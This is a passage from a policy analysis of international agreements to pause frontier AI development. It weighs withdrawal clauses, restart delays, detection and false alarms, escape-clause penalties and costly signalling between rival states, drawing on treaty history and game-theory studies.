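An outsider that built in four months would start training two and a half months before the member, while one that took 12 months would start five and a half months after the member. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If members could track chips well, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period.

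Finke's notice period protects a country that wants to resume development, so a shorter period is better for that country. MIRI's 12-month notice period gives the other members time to disarm a country that is leaving. But Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, and MIRI's draft tries to create that situation by denying chips to outsiders.

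### Would states sign what they cannot leave?

Governments may not want to sign an agreement that is this hard to leave. Finke expects their views on AI to change faster than their views in most other fields, so they will probably want a plausible way out. They are also more likely to break an agreement that constrains them too much. The table shows how countries could leave some earlier treaties, and what happened.

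| Treaty | How a country could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years' notice, with the treaty ending no earlier than December 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea left in 2003, though many members do not recognise its withdrawal |
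| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left, but members have accused one another of violations |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | One year's notice, after an initial four years | Nobody has left |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | One year's notice, after an initial three years | The United States has given notice twice |
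| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months' notice, but not during an armed conflict | Nobody has left, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined |

Every treaty in the table allows withdrawal, which suggests that governments value the option but doesn't show that they would have refused to sign without it. The nuclear powers stayed out of the 2017 treaty even though it allows withdrawal, presumably because they did not want to give up their weapons. None of these treaties required a departing country to hand over equipment, so they cannot show how governments would respond to Article XV.

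The record also suggests that a treaty can last even if its members have a right to leave. Only one country has withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190 members. But a country can also stay in a treaty and break it, as Boris Yeltsin admitted his country had done with the Biological Weapons Convention. A country that found it too hard to leave an AI agreement might likewise stay in and cheat, which would give the others less warning than an open withdrawal.

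A country might still be able to leave an agreement that has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving in some cases. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, which is when the agreement would be under most strain.

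States have signed at least one major treaty with no withdrawal clause, the UN Charter. The most powerful countries had less to fear from it because they received vetoes in the Security Council. MIRI's draft would similarly give the United States and China control of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus when to amend the agreement. However, a Security Council veto mostly protects a country from new obligations, while the consensus rule in MIRI's draft would also let either country block the other from lifting existing ones.

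## How easy restarting affects trust and the temptation to defect

MIRI's draft treaty would make restarting very slow, whereas a company that keeps its training team together hopes to restart within weeks. Either choice changes how much a rival could gain by cheating and how long everyone would have to react if the restraint collapsed.

### Three delays

Suppose that A and B have stopped at the same level of capability, and B secretly resumes. B pulls ahead until A has noticed, decided to respond and brought its own training back to full speed:

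head start = B's rate of progress × (time to detect + time to decide + A's restart time)

This invented example counts time from when B's forbidden work reaches full speed, since B can try to prepare in secret. A needs eight weeks to detect the breach and four more to decide what to do. Restarting then takes two weeks if A's capacity is warm, or ten if it is cold and the team has dispersed. Work proceeds at the normal pace, and dangerous capability is 26 weeks of work beyond the level at which both stopped.

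| Weeks | Both warm | Both cold |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 8 | 8 |
| Time to decide | 4 | 4 |
| A's restart time | 2 | 10 |
| B's head start after cheating | 14 | 22 |
| Time from an open collapse to dangerous capability | 28 | 36 |

In an open collapse, the agreement ends on a known day and both parties restart at once, so the last row adds the restart time to the 26 weeks of remaining work.

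Warm capacity shortens both the lead B can gain by cheating and the time left after a collapse by eight weeks. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how large a lead B needs. If B needs 20 weeks to secure a lasting advantage, it would gain by cheating a rival with cold capacity but not one with warm capacity, so warm capacity protects the agreement. If B needs only ten weeks, it is tempted to cheat either rival, and if it needs 30, it is not tempted to cheat either. At ten or 30 weeks, warm capacity therefore doesn't affect B's choice and only shortens the time left after a collapse.

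Faster detection has no such drawback. If inspectors could spot a breach in two weeks instead of eight, B's head start over a cold rival would fall to 16 weeks, and both would still have 36 weeks after a collapse. But detection may get slower during a long pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make verification much harder.

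B could also prepare quietly and then resume in the open. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for finding covert violations do not prevent overt ones. With no detection delay, B would gain six weeks on a warm rival and 14 weeks on a cold one.

All these figures are based on a steady rate of progress. If B advanced twice as fast, perhaps because AI was doing more of its research, it would finish the remaining 26 weeks of work in 13. It would then reach dangerous capability a week before A was back at full speed, even if A had kept its capacity on warm standby.

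### A response window that shrinks

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a fuller model of two countries, in which the follower starts six months behind. Learning from the leader initially provides 81% of the follower's progress, and its own research provides the rest. The contribution from learning shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The leader would therefore have 12 months to discover a secret advance by the follower and respond.

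If both countries pause but keep adding compute, this window shrinks even though neither has improved its models. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when the window is shorter, and Gan finds that the agreement can hold only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. With the example's assumed payoffs, the agreement can hold only until month 18.9 of the pause, when the window falls below the required 6.89 months.

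Gan's example treats the whole catch-up time as available for a response. A slow restart would use some of it up. Ten weeks is about 2.3 months, so with cold capacity the catch-up time would have to be at least

6.89 + 2.3 ≈ 9.2 months

If we interpolate between Gan's figures, the pause would fall below that around month 10, or around month 17 with a two-week restart.

Cheaper monitoring would help more. Halving its cost would keep the agreement workable until month 31.8, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start. Racing remains a stable outcome in the model even when cooperation is workable, because each country does best to race if it expects the other to. The dates deserve little weight, since Gan assumes the payoffs and takes several other figures from an AI Futures Project scenario. The shrinking window also depends on compute growing during the pause, as in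 the dry tinder objection to Plan A.

### When one side can restart faster

If A stays warm while B goes cold, A would gain 22 weeks by cheating and B only 14, so the better-prepared party has more to gain and less to fear. Even without cheating, A would be training eight weeks before B if the agreement ended openly. A snapback that released both parties after a complaint would therefore give A a lawful way to take that lead, and B would have reason to suspect any complaint A made.

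B might refuse to sign, or it might pay to keep its own capacity warm. The earlier rule for deciding whether warm capacity is worth its cost included only the owner's savings, but one party's readiness gives the other a reason to spend money matching it.

An agreement could compensate for the difference by making A wait eight weeks longer than B to restart after a collapse. That would remove A's incentive to end the agreement lawfully, though A might ignore the rule once the agreement had ended. Inspecting A more closely would be a poor substitute, because B would have to detect A's cheating immediately to cut A's gain from 22 weeks to 14.

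A party with a large lead can respond to cheating more slowly without falling behind. If A were cold and 30 weeks ahead, it would still lead by eight weeks after B cheated, whereas the same breach by an equal would put A 22 weeks behind. Gan likewise finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American companies that are only weeks apart would probably need faster detection and restarts than the United States needs against China.

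### Letting the clause act by itself

An automatic trigger removes the time spent deciding whether to respond. In the example, this would cut B's head start over a warm rival from 14 weeks to ten. The trigger also makes the response more believable. A rival that expects a long debate may hope that the other side will split or decide that a small breach isn't worth answering, as the Europeans seem to have decided about Iran for six years.

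The main problem is false alarms. Suppose that monitoring wrongly reports a breach in 2% of the months in which a party is honest. For one honest party,

chance of at least one false alarm in five years = 1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

With two honest parties, the chance is 91%. If an alarm ended the agreement automatically, the agreement would probably fail although nobody had cheated.

Most alarms could be false even if cheating does happen. If parties cheat in 1% of months, and monitoring catches 90% of those cases but also wrongly flags 2% of the honest months, then 10,000 months of monitoring would produce 90 true alarms and 198 false ones. A false alarm can also lead to the training it wrongly reported. If party A resumes training because it mistakenly believes that party B has cheated, B's inspectors will correctly report that A is training, which sets off B's own trigger and leaves both in a race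 that neither chose.

Requiring a second alarm from an independent source would cut the five-year risk for one honest party from 70% to about 2%, while still catching 81% of cheating. But two sources are rarely fully independent. An unusual inference job might resemble training in both its power use and its network traffic.

Parties may also disagree about what the evidence means. Finke found a trade-off between accurate conditions and easily verified ones, which seems to apply to triggers too. Inspectors can count chips fairly objectively, but the count is weak evidence of whether someone is doing dangerous research. If the trigger were dangerous research itself, someone would have to judge whether it had occurred, which would bring back the delay and the argument over who decides.

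A compromise is to make preparation automatic and leave the decision to resume to people. After an alarm, A could recall its team and test its cluster while officials examined the evidence. With cold capacity, deciding and restarting would together take ten weeks instead of 14, and B's head start would fall from 22 weeks to 18. Automatic resumption would be no faster, because the restart takes longer than the decision. If the parties kept warm capacity, B's head start would be 12 weeks under the compromise, compared with ten under a fully automatic trigger. A false alarm would waste some money but would not end the restraint, provided that B knew from the agreement to expect these preparations and A had to stand down if the alarm proved false.

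### Matching a breach or ending the agreement

Releasing everyone from restraint after any breach is a severe threat, but parties may be reluctant to carry it out. A proportionate response could let A train for as long as B had cheated, while B stopped, and then return both to restraint. If B knew A would recover the lost 14 weeks, B would have less reason to cheat. The naval treaty of 1936 allowed a proportionate response but provided no way to return to the old limit.

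With AI, matching a breach uses up part of the safety margin. After B cheated for 14 weeks and A caught up, both would be only 12 weeks of work from dangerous capability. A second breach of the same length would take B past that threshold, so the parties could match a breach of this size only once.

Another option is to compensate A with something other than capability. B might surrender chips, accept a lower limit on compute or pay a fine. These penalties would not undo the advance B had made by cheating, but they would avoid pushing the frontier further. They suit small breaches best, because a fine would hardly reassure A if B were already close to a decisive lead.

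### Why using an escape clause should cost something

The most developed theory of temporary exits concerns trade agreements. Many of these agreements let a government suspend a concession when imports threaten one of its industries. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, ask how large the penalty for doing so should be. In their model, two governments repeatedly choose whether to keep their trade barriers low. Each faces political pressure that varies unpredictably, so the gain from breaking the agreement is small in some periods and very large in others.

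The traditional way to sustain cooperation in such a game is a "grim trigger", under which one breach ends cooperation for good. This works only if the parties value the future enough to resist the largest temptation they will ever face. Shorter punishments can also sustain cooperation, although Rosendorff and Milner cite earlier work suggesting that they sustain less of it. In Rosendorff and Milner's own scheme, a government may break the rules for one period if it openly pays a penalty. It then returns to cooperation, and the other parties do not retaliate.

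The penalty has an upper limit, K, at which a government would be equally willing to accept the penalty or leave the agreement for good. Suppose that K is 6 and that, out of ten years, there are seven in which breaking the agreement is worth 1, two in which it is worth 3, and one crisis year in which it is worth 10.

| Penalty | When the government uses the clause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Every year | The agreement survives but restrains nobody |
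| 5 | Crisis years only | The government complies in nine years out of ten |
| 8 | Never | The first crisis ends the agreement, which has a 35% chance of lasting ten years |

The world trade system provides some evidence for the model. Governments that used the main escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) had to compensate exporters or accept retaliation. They invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Between 1970 and 2001 they used the anti-dumping rules, which required neither, more than 2,000 times. The escape clause also required stronger proof of injury, but negotiators evidently thought that compensation and retaliation mattered too. In the 1990s they barred retaliation for the first three years, partly to draw governments back to the escape clause.

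Rosendorff and Milner also expect escape clauses to make agreements easier to reach, since governments bargain less fiercely over terms they can temporarily suspend. Limiting how long an agreement lasts may also help. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, reports that the typical agreement in a random sample has a finite duration, including over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* argues that states may refuse to commit at all if they expect their gains to change with circumstances, and finds that greater uncertainty makes finite terms more common. Uncertainty about AI is unusually large, so a short agreement with a review date may be easier to sign than an indefinite one.

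Finke notes that developers who expect an agreement to lapse could spend its last months preparing to speed up. If both parties in the example prepared this way, they would begin training on the day of expiry and be 26 weeks from dangerous capability, however cold their capacity had once been. Renegotiation works less well when results are noisy, according to *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, presumably because the parties learn less from experience.

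Opinio Juris' *IL/IR Symposium* (2013) describes the same difficulty for treaties generally. Exits that are too easy encourage parties to use them for self-serving reasons, while exits that are too hard may prevent agreement or lead to widespread violations.

A party that exits an AI restraint commitment could have to forfeit a deposit, lose chips temporarily or accept more intrusive inspections. OpenAI's competitor clause requires a public acknowledgement, which is also a burden, though probably a light one.

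### Where AI differs from trade

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, governments can always return to where they were, for example by lowering a tariff they raised a year earlier. But a developer that trains a forbidden model for a year keeps what it has learned. Tolerated breaches of an AI agreement would therefore add up, so it could allow far fewer of them than a trade agreement can.

A government is willing to accept the penalty because it places a high value on future cooperation. If a party believed that superintelligence would give it permanent control, it would see little future cooperation to protect. K would then fall towards zero, and the party would leave the agreement rather than accept any penalty large enough to matter.

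The model also assumes that a government breaks the rules openly and visibly accepts a penalty. An international body only has to tell the other governments that it has done so. A developer that could hide its training would have no reason to accept a penalty voluntarily, so an escape clause cannot replace inspection.

The two governments in the model are identical, so they can easily agree on a penalty. Rosendorff and Milner expect unequal governments to disagree, with the one more exposed to lobbying preferring a lower penalty. In an AI agreement, the party that can restart faster would probably also want a low penalty, since it would gain more from leaving.

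In their model, the pressure to leave is domestic, whereas most AI proposals focus on a rival abroad. They suggest that arms control treaties seldom have escape clauses because domestic pressure on them changes less suddenly. AI may be closer to trade, since companies and investors would lobby constantly against a pause, and a government might use a rival's supposed cheating as an excuse to give in. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, consider the case where only a government itself knows how much pressure it faces. A government's claim to have secret intelligence about a rival's training run would be similarly hard to check, which is another reason to require a government to give something up when it leaves.

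### What a reversible step tells a rival

A pause that a developer can abandon without loss may be weak evidence of its intentions, because a developer hoping its rivals will relax would announce one just as an honest developer would. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their intentions believable. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. A pause does neither if the developer loses nothing by starting or ending it.

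Kydd (2000) applied this reasoning to reassurance. Trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. In a later version of the model, the parties meet twice, and the stakes of the first meeting must be high enough that a hostile party would rather exploit it than wait for the second. If the stakes are too high, even a well-meaning party will not take the risk.

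Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the later version on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for small sums. Well-meaning players earned most when both sides cooperated, while the others earned most by exploiting a cooperative partner. Well-meaning players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much, so cooperation was better evidence of good intentions when the first-round stakes were higher. Pairs of well-meaning players were most likely to end up cooperating when those stakes were in between.

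The mechanism worked less well than the theory predicts. When players began with little trust, 60–80% of well-meaning pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. An experiment with students playing for a dollar is weak evidence about how governments behave, but the result suggests that one well-chosen gesture might not overcome the distrust between the United States and China.

Visible readiness to restart may even suggest an intention to restart. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) describes "reducible costs", the upfront costs of preparations that make a later action less costly. Packing one's bags during a quarrel, for example, makes a threat to move out more believable. Similarly, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from Guantanamo during the Cuban missile crisis, which reduced the potential losses from a war. In a survey experiment with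 1,707 American adults, such preparations made a threat of war more credible even when they were cheap, while other kinds of signal helped only when they were expensive.

A training team on standby helps persuade a rival that the team's owner would respond to cheating, but it looks the same if the owner plans to cheat. It also improves the owner's chances in a race, much as mobilising troops improves an army's chances in a war (Slantchev 2005, *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*). A rival therefore has to plan for what the team could do, whatever its owner intends.

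### Readiness that a rival can inspect

The answer to this objection is that a hedge makes it safer to take the first step. In Yoder and Haynes' illustration of the game, a well-meaning party gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it alone defects, 0 if both defect and −1 if its rival exploits it. Let t be the probability that the rival is well-meaning and will cooperate. Cooperating then pays if

2t − (1 − t) > t, or t > 50%

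If warm capacity reduced the loss from being exploited to a quarter of its size,

2t − 0.25(1 − t) > t, or t > 20%

When restarting is easy, a party that thinks its rival is probably hostile could still sensibly try restraint. But because that party risks less, its restraint is weaker evidence of its intentions. The rival's good behaviour is also weaker evidence of the rival's intentions, since a hostile rival would gain less by exploiting a party that can recover quickly.

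The parties can make up for this by accepting modest sacrifices that others can see, especially ones that would hurt a cheat more than an honest party. For example, a developer could let a rival's inspectors watch its standby cluster. Any developer would give up some privacy this way, but a dishonest one would also lose its chance to start in secret. In the earlier example, if inspectors cut detection time from eight weeks to two, B's head start over a warm rival would fall from 14 weeks to eight.

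The revenue a developer loses each week of a pause is also a visible cost. Quek calls such costs "instalment costs" and points out that they may need some form of hand-tying, because whoever promises them can stop paying. A developer could therefore put up a large deposit that it would forfeit if it resumed without cause. It would get the deposit back if an agreed adjudicator found that a rival had defected first, so the deposit would not deter it from resuming in response.

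Inspection can create a security risk as well as a financial cost. Gan cites an argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security, but leaves that risk out of the model. A standby cluster holds the weights and methods its owner would need to win a race, so its owner would be least willing to show inspectors the capacity that most needs inspecting.
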